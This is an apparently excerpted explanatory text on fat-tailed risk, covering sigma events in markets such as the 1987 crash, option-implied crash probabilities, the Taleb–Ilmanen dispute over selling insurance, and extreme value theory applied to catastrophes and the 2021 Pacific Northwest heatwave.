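So far the tests have mostly checked whether an outcome passed some threshold. Taleb (2019) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that when tails are fat, we can learn little about losses from good answers to such yes-or-no questions.

Multiplying a disaster's loss threshold by the probability of exceeding it underestimates the expected loss, because it leaves out how far losses go past the threshold. This excess is small under a Gaussian but grows with the threshold under a power law. If the threshold has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded, the true expected loss under a Gaussian is 6% higher than the estimate. Under a power law, it is 50% higher for a tail exponent of 3 and 11 times as high for an exponent of 1.1, however rare the event.

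Taleb gives the example of a fund that earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's market move. A forecaster predicts that the average move over seven days will be less than 1. If the moves are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.71 and the fund gains 2. If the market doesn't move for six days and then moves by 5, the average is again 0.71, but the fund loses 18. The forecast is right both times. He also cites Morgan Stanley, which in 2007 correctly expected American house prices to fall, but arranged its trades to profit from a mild fall and lost $10 billion when the fall was severe.

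The Brier score, the usual score for yes-or-no forecasts, makes the problem even harder to see. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the penalty for a single forecast is at most 1 however large the disaster. If the Student-t is correct, a forecaster who gives a 5-sigma event the Gaussian probability has an expected penalty only 0.0000026 higher than one who gives the right probability. But that forecaster would sell a ticket that pays out if the event happens for about 1/5,650 of its value. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, find that squared error is a good guide to the cost of misjudged probabilities in ordinary bets, but they explicitly exclude unlikely events with large consequences.

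Taleb goes too far when he dismisses calibration as an academic exercise outside narrow bets. People need the probability itself when an outcome either happens or doesn't, such as a candidate winning an election or a patient surviving an operation. When losses vary in size, forecasts at several thresholds can recover much of the distribution. For example, the chances of a flood above 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres help estimate the expected damage. But they don't show how far above 5 metres the water might rise, and with a fat tail much of the expected damage may come from those higher floods.

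## Market crashes and the price of crash insurance

Financial markets produce a new outcome every trading day, and traders bet large sums on the extreme ones. By August 2007, a Goldman Sachs hedge fund had lost 27% of its value that year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, explained that the bank had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

### How rare is a 25-sigma day?

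One commentator at the time considered a 25-sigma move a once-in-100,000-years event. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated that a Gaussian implies one 25-sigma day in about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, assuming 250 trading days a year. Under the same assumptions, a once-in-100,000-years day would be a move of about 5.4 sigma.

Their table gives the daily probability as 3.057 × 10⁻¹³⁶ per cent, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸. Later they drop the per cent sign and square 3.057 × 10⁻¹³⁶ to get the chance of two such days in a row, so their answer is 10,000 times too high. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that nobody could be that unlucky.

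In a footnote to the same paper, Dowd and colleagues accept that real losses have fat tails but call this irrelevant. They ask what it would matter if the true probability were 3.057 × 10⁻³⁶ instead of 3.057 × 10⁻¹³⁶, and invite anyone who disagrees to do the calculation. The result depends on the tail exponent, as the table below shows for distributions with the same standard deviation.

| Distribution of daily moves | One 25-sigma day in about |
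|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 100 million years |
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 2,100 years |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 295 years |

With 10 degrees of freedom the footnote is right for practical purposes, but markets have fatter tails than that. *Large Stock Market Price Drawdowns Are Outliers*, by Johansen and Sornette, reports estimates of 2 to 4 for the tail exponent of market returns. With an exponent of 3, a 25-sigma day has a probability of about 1.4 in 100,000. That is rare for any one price, but Viniar spoke of "things", and a large bank follows many prices. If it followed 1,000 unrelated ones, it would see three or four 25-sigma falls a year.

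Fat tails do not explain "several days in a row" so easily. If daily price moves are independent, a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom gives two consecutive 25-sigma days in the same price about once in 22 million years. Either the days were not independent, or the bank's sigma was far too small for that month's conditions.

### What one extreme value should do to a belief

In his statement, Viniar assumed that the model was right and the events were extraordinary. We can use Bayes' theorem to compare that explanation with the possibility that the model was wrong.

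In *Six sigma events*, Cook imagines someone who is 99% sure that a quantity is Gaussian with a sigma of 1. They give the other 1% to an only mildly fat-tailed distribution, a Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom and the same sigma. They then see a single value above 6. The probability of such a value is about 2.7 in 100,000 under the Student-t and about 1 in a billion under the Gaussian, so it is about 27,000 times as probable under the Student-t. Their odds should therefore move from 99 to 1 for the Gaussian to about 272 to 1 for the Student-t.

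Cook calls 272 the Bayes factor, but it is the posterior odds, meaning the odds after the evidence. The Bayes factor is the multiplier, 27,000. He correctly gives 27,000 as the posterior odds for someone who began with no preference.

One of Cook's readers pointed out that the number of other observations matters too. Suppose the person has also seen 1,000 values whose spread matches a Gaussian exactly. Each ordinary value favours the Gaussian very slightly, and together they favour it by a factor of about 440. The person should still prefer the Gaussian to this Student-t, by about 1.6 to 1.

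That is not a reason to keep the Gaussian, because the person could have considered other alternatives. Suppose the quantity is Gaussian except for one observation in 10,000, when sigma is ten times as large. Under this model, a value above 6 is about as probable as under Cook's Student-t, and the 1,000 ordinary values are almost as probable as under the pure Gaussian. If the person had given this model the 1%, they should now prefer it to the pure Gaussian by about 250 to 1. A single extreme value can therefore show that a model is wrong without showing which model should replace it.

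Taleb applies the same reasoning to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 and whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. He reports hearing at least two partners describe the loss as a "10 sigma" event, which implied that nobody was to blame. In his comparison, such an event has a probability of about 1 in 10²³ under a Gaussian and 1 in 203 under a Student-t with 2 degrees of freedom. Even someone who was 99.9999% sure of the Gaussian before the loss should afterwards give it a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

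The standard deviation is infinite with 2 degrees of freedom, so Taleb matches the scale of the two curves instead. In a stricter comparison, with 3 degrees of freedom and equal standard deviations, the person should still abandon the Gaussian at odds of about 28 trillion to 1.

Taleb's rule of thumb is to reject the Gaussian after any event beyond 4 or 5 sigma. But 4 sigma is too low a threshold for someone who watches many quantities. If the daily changes in 1,000 prices were Gaussian, there would be about eight one-day falls of more than 4 sigma each year. Another of Cook's readers was not surprised to see 6-sigma events in a simulation with billions of trials, since a Gaussian would produce a few in that many.

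### When sigma changes from day to day

Another explanation for strings of extreme days is volatility clustering, the tendency of markets to have calm periods and turbulent ones. A move that would be astonishing in a calm month may be ordinary in a turbulent one. If moves are Gaussian but sigma changes over time, their overall distribution is a scale mixture, which can have a fat tail.

GARCH models, which economists use to forecast volatility, make this precise. In the simplest version, tomorrow's variance is

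σ²(tomorrow) = ω + a · (today's surprise)² + b · σ²(today)

where ω, a and b are constants estimated from past data. A large move raises the forecast for the next day, and the effect fades slowly.

The hardest test for such models is the crash of Monday 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by 20.5%. *October's Market Demons* (Chandrashekaran, 1998) fitted a GARCH model to data ending in September 1987 and compared its forecasts with what followed. Daily returns over the two decades it covers had a standard deviation of 0.96%.

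| Date in October 1987 | Return | In sigmas, with sigma fixed at 0.96% | GARCH forecast of sigma | In sigmas, using the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −2.95% | 3.1 | 1.08% | 2.8 |
| 16 | −5.16% | 5.4 | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| 19 | −20.47% | 21.4 | 1.55% | 13.3 |
| 21 | +9.10% | 9.4 | 4.04% | 2.2 |
| 26 | −8.28% | 8.7 | 4.15% | 2.0 |

The model accounts well for the days after the crash. The moves on the 21st and 26th would each be practically impossible under a Gaussian with a fixed sigma, but they were only about 2 sigma when measured against the model's forecast of sigma. A bank using an out-of-date sigma could therefore record extreme events several days in a row.

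The model does much worse on the crash itself. A 13-sigma fall has a Gaussian probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, so letting volatility change is not enough if the shocks are still Gaussian. But it does mean the shocks don't need as fat a tail. With sigma fixed, a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom gives a fall as large as that of the 19th about once in 185 years. With the GARCH forecast for that day, a thinner-tailed Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom gives one about once in 168 years.

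Chandrashekaran also calculated that, if sigma is fixed, the chance of at least one such day in a century is 1.5% with 5 degrees of freedom, 8.9% with 4 and 43% with 3. His statistical tests clearly rejected the lognormal distribution and the version with 5 degrees of freedom, but gave only weak evidence against the version with 3. His data included the crash, so that one day had some influence on which curve seemed to fit best.

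A daily model also misses changes within the day. Bates (2019) points out that the price of S&P 500 futures, contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date, took all of 19 October to fall 28%. If volatility rose during the morning, the afternoon's losses were less surprising than a forecast from the previous Friday would suggest. On this view, the crash was a rapid series of large moves rather than a single 13-sigma shock.

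Johansen and Sornette find further evidence that crash days are connected. The Dow Jones index fell by 3.8%, 2.4% and 4.6% on the three trading days before its 22.6% fall on the 19th. They fitted an exponential distribution to daily losses and found that, if days were independent, a run of three losses at least this large would have a probability of about 3.5 in 100 million. The probability for all four days was about 10⁻²³. The four-day probability is so small largely because the exponential distribution has a thin tail and makes a 22.6% fall extremely unlikely, so the three earlier days are better evidence against independence.

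Forced selling is one reason for the connection. In 1987 many large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy that sells shares or futures automatically as the market falls. Each round of sales lowered prices and triggered more. Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that such selling pressure can cause a crash even when the amounts look small compared with the whole market. Crowded trades have a similar effect. Other funds had copied Long-Term Capital Management's positions, so when one of them sold to raise cash, the others' holdings lost value.

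Neither mechanism justifies a fixed Gaussian, but both affect how a bettor should price crash insurance. Someone who believes in a fixed fat-tailed distribution would charge the same price every day, while someone who believes volatility changes would charge little in calm periods and a lot in turbulent ones. Varying the price this way is reasonable on most days, but on the eve of the 1987 crash the GARCH volatility forecast was only 1.55%, so insurance priced from it with Gaussian shocks would have cost almost nothing.

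### Six sigma in Japan

On 20 January 2026 the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Japan's bond market had made a "six standard deviation move" over the previous two days. Under a Gaussian, a move of that size in one direction has a probability of about 1 in a billion. A trading year has about 125 separate two-day periods, so we would expect one such move in roughly 8 million years, compared with one every 8.4 years under the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom. In Bloomberg's *Bessent Gets in Touch With Japan as Treasuries Get Roiled* (2026), dealers called the second day's trading the most chaotic in recent memory, which fits a move expected every 8.4 years much better than one expected every 8 million years.

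The news prompted Cook, in *Sigmas and Student*, to ask how probable a 6-sigma event can be under any Student-t distribution. As the tail gets fatter, the probability rises to a maximum of about 1 in 1,000, then falls towards zero as the degrees of freedom approach 2, because sigma also grows and the variance becomes infinite. Cook puts the Gaussian probability at about 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times too high, but correcting it strengthens his argument that the Gaussian model is probably wrong.

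Bessent did not say what period his sigma came from. If volatility had already doubled, the same move was only 3 sigma, and even a Gaussian would produce one about every six years. So we can't tell from a single event whether Japanese bonds have fat-tailed shocks or a changing sigma. Bloomberg's *Charting the Global Economy* (2026) reports that $280 million of trading set off the rout in a $7.2 trillion market. That suggests a shortage of willing buyers, which a sigma estimated from normal trading would not reflect.

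### How option prices reveal a distribution

Traders also express beliefs about crashes directly, by buying and selling options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, called the strike. If an index is at 100, a put with a strike of 80 pays nothing unless the index ends below 80. If the index ends at 70, the put pays 10. Puts with low strikes are therefore insurance against a crash.

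The prices of puts with neighbouring strikes give the price of a simple bet. Suppose puts on the index with strikes of 79, 80 and 81 cost 50, 55 and 61 cents, and ignore interest. A trader who buys the 81 put and sells the 80 put pays 6 cents. They receive $1 if the index ends below 80, nothing if it ends above 81, and an amount in between otherwise. This is almost a bet that pays $1 if the index ends below 80.5, so its price implies a probability of 6%. In the same way, the puts at 80 and 79 imply a 5% probability that the index ends below 79.5. The implied probability that it ends between 79.5 and 80.5 is therefore 1%.

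Repeating this at every strike gives the whole distribution. In the limit, the density at strike K is

f(K) = e^(rT) · ∂²P/∂K²

where P is the price of the put, r the interest rate and T the time until the option expires. Jackwerth (2004), in *Option-Implied Risk-Neutral Distributions and Risk Aversion*, credits the result to Breeden and Litzenberger, who published it in 1978 for call options, which give the right to buy. In practice there are gaps between strikes, and few people trade the lowest ones, so researchers have to smooth the prices and the far tail is the least certain part of the result.

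The standard formula for pricing options, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, assumes that the asset's final price is lognormal. Traders often quote an option by its implied volatility, the sigma that makes the formula match the market price. If traders believed that assumption, every strike would have the same implied volatility. According to Jackwerth, that was roughly true of S&P 500 options from the start of trading in 1986 until the crash of October 1987. Afterwards, low strikes had much higher implied volatilities than high ones.

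*Recovering Probability Distributions from Option Prices* (Jackwerth and Rubinstein, 1996) found that, after the crash, option prices implied that a 3-sigma fall over a year, or about 36%, was roughly 10 times as likely as under the lognormal. A 4-sigma fall, or about 46%, was roughly 100 times as likely. Multiplying the one-sided normal probabilities by these factors gives about 1.4% and 0.3%. The Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom gives 0.7% and 0.3%.

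In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Benzoni, Collin-Dufresne and Goldstein (2011) compared the implied volatility of two kinds of options from 1985 to 2006: one-month puts with a strike 10% below the index, and options with a strike at its current level. Before the crash, the puts' implied volatility was 1.8 percentage points higher on average. The gap jumped to more than 10 points on the day of the crash and averaged 8.2 points afterwards. By the Black–Scholes formula, raising volatility from 14% to 24% makes a one-month put 10% below the index 33 times as expensive.

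Benzoni and colleagues explain the lasting change as Bayesian learning. In their model, investors are unsure how large a typical crash is and revise their beliefs only when one happens. Crashes are rare, so the beliefs they form in 1987 persist for decades. This would be a market version of Cook's example, with one extreme observation permanently changing the price of crash insurance.

Option prices also help test whether changing volatility alone can explain crashes. Bates (1997), in *Post-'87 Crash Fears in S&P 500 Futures Options*, fitted two models to prices from 1988 to 1993. A model with only changing volatility could match the high price of crash insurance, but only with implausible settings, such as volatility that itself varied wildly. Adding sudden jumps in the index gave much more plausible results. The prices traders agreed on reflected fat-tailed shocks as well as changing volatility.

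### Why the price overstates the belief

Economists call the probabilities implied by option prices "risk-neutral" because these probabilities would equal people's beliefs only if people did not mind risk. The price of a bet, like de Finetti's fair price, reveals a belief only if a dollar is worth the same to the bettor whether the bet wins or loses. Crash insurance pays out when most investors have just become poorer and so value an extra dollar more.

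Jackwerth gives a simple example. A share costs $1 today and will be worth either $1.2214 or $0.8187 in a year. The chance of the rise is 90% and of the fall 10%. A bond also costs $1 and will be worth $1.10 in either case. Let u be today's price of a ticket that pays $1 after a rise, and d the price of one that pays $1 after a fall. The prices of the share and the bond require

1.2214u + 0.8187d = 1 and 1.1u + 1.1d = 1

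which gives u = 0.635 and d = 0.274. Adding a year's interest of 10% turns these into risk-neutral probabilities of 70% and 30%. Everyone in the example knows that the chance of a fall is 10%, yet the market prices it at 30%.

However, the premium alone can't easily account for Jackwerth and Rubinstein's result. Suppose real returns are lognormal and investors value an extra dollar 16 times as much when their wealth halves, which is a fairly strong dislike of risk. The risk-neutral distribution is then also lognormal, with its centre about 0.6 sigma lower. Since this kind of risk aversion doesn't fatten the tail, it doesn't explain why the market priced a 46% fall at 100 times its lognormal probability.

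It does affect the probability we should infer from the price. A fall 4 sigma below the market's centre would be 4.6 sigma below the centre these investors expect, which has a lognormal probability of 2 in a million. A hundred times that is 0.02%, or once in about 5,000 years. Taken at face value, the price implies a crash once in about 300 years, which would exaggerate the chance about fifteenfold, although these investors would still have a fat-tailed belief.

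If investors have a special dislike of crashes, the premium could explain more. Option prices for individual companies suggest that they may. Benzoni and colleagues note that implied volatilities vary much less from strike to strike for single shares than for the index. Earlier researchers concluded that differences in how share and index prices move could not fully explain this. A fall in the whole market hurts nearly every investor at once, so investors have more reason to pay extra for protection against it than against a fall in one share, which hurts few people.

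### Does selling crash insurance pay?

If investors overpay for protection, people who sell it should profit in the long run. Ilmanen (2012) reviewed the research in *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?* and concluded that sellers of insurance against financial catastrophe had earned positive long-run returns in a wide range of markets, while buyers had done poorly.

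Taleb (2013) replied in a letter to the same journal that the evidence could not support this because Ilmanen had left out the largest losses. Ilmanen's review excluded the crash of 1987. It counted some trades that resemble insurance, but not bank loans, which earn a steady income until many borrowers default at once. Taleb cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that losses in 2008 exceeded $5 trillion, enough in his view to wipe out all the gains anyone had ever made from selling such risks.

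Taleb also argues that a few decades of data are far too short. In his most extreme example, an option 20 sigma from the current price loses a little value each day, and a 20-sigma move pays the owner 230,000 times that daily loss. A seller would need about 920 years of premiums to cover one payout. Taleb asks for more than 2,000 years of data without a crash before calling the sale safe. If crashes came at the break-even rate of one in 920 years, there would still be an 11% chance of seeing none in 2,000 years. Under the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, a 20-sigma day comes about once in 150 years, so the seller would lose heavily.

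The same difficulty arises with less extreme events. Suppose someone sells a ticket each year that pays out if the market falls 46%, and sets the price using the 0.3% chance that option prices implied. If the true chance is 1% a year, they are charging less than a third of what the ticket is worth, but they still have a 74% chance of going 30 years without a payout.

A seller can also go bankrupt without a crash. When traders become frightened, implied volatility rises, and the price of distant options rises much faster. According to Taleb, an option 10 sigma away becomes 27 times as expensive if implied volatility doubles and 143 times as expensive if it quadruples. Implied volatility had quadrupled at least six times in the previous 25 years. A seller who has to put up cash as the price rises may run out before the option expires. Taleb says this ruined the speculator Victor Niederhoffer,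 and that the options that bankrupted him expired worthless a few weeks later.

Taleb's third complaint is about how researchers measure returns. Suppose a trader twice buys a contract that pays according to the square of volatility, at a price equivalent to 10%. Volatility is then 4% in one period and 15% in the next. The average is 9.5%, so an analyst who compares average volatilities would conclude that the trader overpaid. But the average of the squares is 120.5, compared with a price of 100, so the trader has made a profit.

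In a response printed after Taleb's letter, Ilmanen denied recommending that anyone sell insurance. He had concluded that sellers earn positive returns in the long run but suffer sharp losses in bad times. He thought the losses explained the long-run returns, because investors demand a higher return from anything that loses money when they can least afford it. He accused Taleb of relying on strong prior beliefs and anecdotes instead of data.

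Both men had a professional interest in the answer. Taleb was affiliated with Universa Investments, a firm known for funds that profit from crashes, and Ilmanen worked for AQR, an investment firm that sold other strategies. They disagree less than the tone of their letters suggests. Taleb accepts that options with strike prices near the current market price are too expensive, and says he used to sell them. These options make up most of the trade, and decades of data are enough to judge them. Taleb is right that the record is too short to judge options that pay only in an extreme crash. Ilmanen's evidence from many markets helps less than it seems to, because different kinds of insurance tend to pay out in the same crisis. But a short record can't show that extreme-crash options are cheap either, and investors' willingness to pay for protection is a good reason to expect buyers to lose on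 average.

We can do a rough calculation for less extreme falls using recent history. The S&P 500 fell by 9% in the week ending 20 November 2026, and *The Stock Market Just Had Its Worst Week in 19 Months* (Phillips, 2026) counts only eight worse weeks in 27 years. Suppose someone had sold a ticket every week that paid $1 if the index fell by at least that much. They would have sold about 1,400 tickets and paid out $9, so the break-even price was 0.64 cents. If we take 2.5% as a typical weekly sigma, such a fall is 3.6 sigma. The Gaussian price is then 0.016 cents, and a seller who charged it would have collected 22 cents in total. The Student-t price, with 3 degrees of freedom, is 0.42 cents, which would have brought in about $5.80.

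A buyer who paid 1 cent for each ticket would have spent about $14 to collect $9. They might still have been satisfied, as people are with fire insurance, because the money arrived in the nine worst weeks. Phillips adds that after six of the eight earlier weeks, the market fell by at least another 17% within a year.

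## Estimating events larger than any on record

Nine bad weeks in 27 years are enough to roughly price a 9% weekly fall in share prices, but we can't price a fall larger than any on record by counting past falls. Engineers face the same problem when they have a century of measurements and must design a sea wall for the worst flood in 10,000 years. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest observations to larger ones. It sets aside the rest of the data because the middle of a distribution provides little information about its tail.

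### Fitting the excesses over a threshold

An analyst first chooses a high threshold u and counts how often the quantity exceeds it. The next step is to fit a curve to the excesses, which are the amounts by which observations pass the threshold. The standard curve is the generalised Pareto distribution. If an observation X exceeds u, the probability that it also exceeds some higher value x is

P(X > x | X > u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/β]^(−1/ξ)

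The scale β sets the size of a typical excess, and the shape parameter ξ (xi) sets how fat the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1/ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes an exponential, exp(−(x − u)/β). If ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit of u + β/|ξ|. Multiplying the formula's result by the number of times a year the quantity passes u gives the yearly frequency of events above x.

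Analysts use this curve because of a theorem that August Balkema, Laurens de Haan and James Pickands proved in the mid-1970s. For nearly every continuous distribution in common use, the excesses follow a generalised Pareto more and more closely as the threshold rises. Analysts therefore don't need to know the original distribution, much as the central limit theorem lets people ignore the details of the influences they add up.

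The theorem doesn't specify ξ or how high the threshold has to be. It also assumes that every observation, including future ones, comes from the same distribution. For a Gaussian, the limiting ξ is zero, but the excesses approach an exponential slowly. An exponential with the correct average excess above 3 sigma overstates the probability of a 6-sigma event by a factor of 34. The lognormal also has a limiting ξ of zero, despite its fat tail. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the ξ that describes the tail locally is 0.62 at the top 1% of values and still 0.36 at the top millionth. An analyst with a real data set would probably mistake the lognormal for a power law.

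### Fifty catastrophes in 500 years

Suppose a record lists 50 catastrophes in 500 years that each killed more than 1 million people, and the fitted β is 1 million. To estimate the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100 million, we start with the excess over the threshold, which is 99 million, or 99 times β. If ξ is 0.5, the bracket is 1 + 0.5 × 99 = 50.5, and raising it to the power of −2 gives a 1 in 2,550 chance that a catastrophe above the threshold is this large. Catastrophes above the threshold happen once in ten years on average, so the yearly chance is about 1 in 25,500.

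| ξ | Expected number of the 50 events above 10 million | Yearly chance of an event above 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 5 | 1 × 10⁻³ |

Two events above 10 million in the record would practically rule out the first row, but would be unremarkable under either of the others.

The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of events above the threshold. With 50 events and an estimate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.21, so the 95% range for ξ runs from 0.08 to 0.92. If β is held fixed, the yearly chance of an event above 100 million rises across that range from about 1 in 3 trillion to 1 in 1,400. But a higher ξ fits the data best with a lower β. Allowing for this narrows the range for the yearly chance to between 1 in 260 billion and 1 in 2,000, which is still too wide to be useful.

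Someone who has to act on a single probability can average over the possible values of ξ, as with an uncertain sigma. If ξ has a Gaussian error of 0.21 and β is held fixed, the average is about 1 in 8,000 a year, three times the chance at the central estimate. Nearly two-thirds of that average comes from values of ξ above 0.71, which have a probability of one in six, and only 4% comes from values below 0.5. The average therefore depends mostly on how much weight the fattest plausible tails should get, and 50 events provide little evidence about that.

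Narrowing the range for ξ to 0.4–0.6 would take about 860 events, or 8,600 years of records at this rate. Even then, the chance of an event above 100 million would be uncertain by a factor of 11.

### Thresholds and the Hill estimator

The threshold must be high enough to exclude ordinary events that don't follow the limiting curve, but low enough to leave enough events to fit. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested this on artificial data that followed a power law only above a known point. The estimated exponent quickly became inaccurate when they set the threshold below that point, and drifted more slowly when they set it above. Many analysts choose the threshold by eye, plotting the estimate against it and looking for a stretch where the estimate stays steady. Others keep the largest tenth of the data. Clauset and colleagues prefer the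 threshold for which the data above it lie closest to the fitted curve. In a deliberately hard test, their method needed about 1,000 observations in the tail to work well.

The Hill estimator is the most popular way to estimate a tail exponent. It divides each observation by the threshold, takes the natural logarithm of each ratio, and averages the logarithms to estimate ξ. Its standard error is ξ/√n, or 0.07 in the example, which is a third of the figure for the generalised Pareto. It is more precise because it assumes that the data follow an exact power law from the threshold upwards.

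That assumption fails in the invented example, where the tail approaches a power law gradually. If the true ξ is 0.5 and β is 1 million, the Hill estimator gives 0.77 on average, with a stated standard error of 0.11. An analyst who trusted this estimate would expect a catastrophe above 100 million about once in 3,900 years instead of once in 25,500. Raising the threshold to 10 million lowers the average estimate to 0.53 but leaves fewer than two events.

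### Averages that leave out the worst

A mean-excess plot is a quick check on the shape of a tail. For each threshold, the analyst averages the amounts by which events exceed it and plots the result. The line is flat for an exponential, falls for a Gaussian, and rises for a fat tail. For a generalised Pareto it is straight, with a slope of ξ/(1 − ξ). In the example with ξ at 0.5, the average excess is 2 million above a threshold of 1 million and 11 million above a threshold of 10 million. The right-hand end of the plot matters most, but it rests on only a handful of events. If ξ is 1 or more, the true average is infinite, so the plotted averages do not converge however much data is collected.

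The average of a sample from a fat-tailed source also usually falls below the true mean. Suppose ξ is 0.9 in the example, so the true average excess is 10 million. In half of all records of 50 events, no excess is larger than about 51 million, and the average excess across those records is only 2.8 million. They miss the larger excesses, which supply 72% of the true mean. The other records raise the overall average to 10 million, some of them because of a single enormous event. An analyst can instead calculate the mean from the fitted curve, which includes events larger than any on record, but the answer then depends on ξ.

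Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposed a measure of how slowly such averages settle. His metric, kappa (κ), compares the typical error of a sum of n draws with that of a single draw, using the average absolute distance from the mean. The ratio of the two is

n^(1/(2 − κ))

For a Gaussian, κ is 0 and the error of the sum grows as √n, so quadrupling the sample halves the error of the average. At a κ of 1, the error of the sum grows as fast as the sample, so more data do not improve the average. Using formulas and simulations, Taleb finds that κ starts at 0.29 for a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and 0.47 for a Pareto with a tail exponent of 3, and that both values fall only slowly as the sample grows.

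He then says that, for distributions with the same average absolute deviation, matching the accuracy of 30 Gaussian draws takes 120 draws from the Student-t and 543 from the Pareto. For the "80/20" Pareto, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth, he says it takes over a billion more.

These answers are too high, because Taleb's formula for converting κ into a sample size does not follow from his own definition. Solving the definition directly gives about 45 draws for the Student-t, about 60 for the Pareto and between one and two million for the 80/20 case. The first figure is close to the 47 draws implied by the central limit theorem, under which the Student-t needs π/2 times as many draws as the Gaussian in large samples. Averages from moderately fat-tailed sources are therefore more reliable than Taleb suggests, but they are still practically useless when the tail exponent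 is near 1.

### Power laws and their rivals

Analysts often identify a power law by plotting tail probability against size on logarithmic axes, where a power law forms a straight line. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 values from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three plots looked roughly straight.

A stricter test fits a power law to the data and measures the largest gap between the curve and the data. It then generates thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each and measures the gap in the same way. It rejects the original power law if no more than 10% of the artificial gaps are larger than the real one. A second test compares how probable the data are under the power law and under its rivals.

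Of 24 data sets that researchers had described as following power laws, 17 passed the first test. The seven that failed included earthquakes, forest fires and the fortunes of the richest Americans. Only one data set, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, convincingly supported a power law over every rival. The lognormal could be ruled out in only one case. A power law with an exponential cut-off, which makes the far tail thin, fitted clearly better than a pure power law for almost a dozen data sets, including solar flares and earthquakes.

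A small sample is often not enough to tell whether a tail is fat at all. Clauset and colleagues had 59 American power cuts above their fitted threshold, slightly more than the 50 catastrophes in the invented record, and could not firmly reject a plain exponential for them. But they did reject the exponential for all but three of their 24 data sets. Their results are evidence against assuming a power law because a plot looks straight, but they don't support using a Gaussian instead.

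The choice between a power law and a lognormal matters more the further we extrapolate. Take a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, and a power law whose tail probability has the same value and slope at the lognormal's 99th percentile. At ten times that percentile, the power law's tail probability is 1.8 times the lognormal's, a difference that could easily go undetected in a modest data set. At a thousand times that percentile, the ratio is about 270.

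Physical limits provide information that the data lack. With ξ at 1, the invented record implies that a catastrophe kills more than 8 billion people about once in 80,000 years, but the world has only about 8 billion people. A pure power law must therefore fail somewhere below that point. Accounting for this limit needn't much reduce the estimate for events that kill 100 million people, since the limit is 80 times larger, but it would greatly change the average loss.

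### Dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette argues that power laws can also underestimate the largest events. He calls events beyond even a fitted fat tail "dragon kings". *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) explains the name by comparing these events to kings, who can be richer than the distribution of their subjects' wealth would suggest. Sornette proposes that dragon kings arise from a mechanism that operates only in the largest events, such as a feedback in which each failure triggers more. The forced selling of October 1987 is a plausible example.

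If this is right, the probability of the largest events can't be estimated from data on ordinary ones, however much there is. But a special mechanism might produce warning signs. Sornette has looked for characteristic oscillations before market crashes and the rupture of materials.

A largest observation that far exceeds the rest is weak evidence for a dragon king, because power laws routinely produce such gaps. In a sample from a Pareto distribution with tail exponent alpha, the chance that the largest value is more than r times the second largest is r^(−alpha), whatever the sample size. When alpha is 1, the largest value is more than twice the second largest in half of samples and more than ten times the second largest in one in ten. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, therefore designed a test of whether the largest observations depart from a power law by more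 than chance allows.

In *Dragon-kings* (2012), Sornette and Ouillon saw clear evidence of dragon-kings in many systems but called the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce. A review, *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), judged the evidence inconclusive in several cases and noted a continuing dispute over earthquakes. The possibility of dragon-kings is a good reason to distrust an extrapolated power law as an upper bound on risk, but it does not provide a better estimate.

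### A heatwave above the upper limit

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and western Canada killed about 900 people. The village of Lytton reached 49.6 °C, a Canadian record. The standard method of extreme value theory implied that the temperatures reached across much of the region were impossible.

Climate scientists usually fit the hottest day of each year instead of the excesses over a threshold. A related theorem leads to the generalised extreme value distribution. If M is the year's highest temperature, then

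P(M ≤ y) = exp{−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ)}

where μ is a typical yearly maximum and s is a scale. The shape parameter ξ means the same as before. Fits to temperatures usually make it negative, which implies an upper limit of μ + s/|ξ|.

Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, fitted this curve to the average temperature over an area that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver, letting μ rise with global warming. The curve fitted the data up to 2020 very well and gave an upper limit of 35.5 °C, with a standard error of about 0.65 °C. The previous record was 34.0 °C, but the temperature in 2021 reached 39.7 °C, more than six standard errors above the estimated limit.

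A fitted upper limit breaks Cromwell's rule, because it gives every higher temperature a probability of zero. Philip and colleagues tried two other fits.

| Treatment of 2021 | ξ | How often such heat would occur |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | about −0.4 | never |
| Left out, but rejecting any curve that makes 2021 impossible | about −0.2 | at most once in 10,000 years |
| Included | between −0.5 and 0 | about once in 1,000 years |

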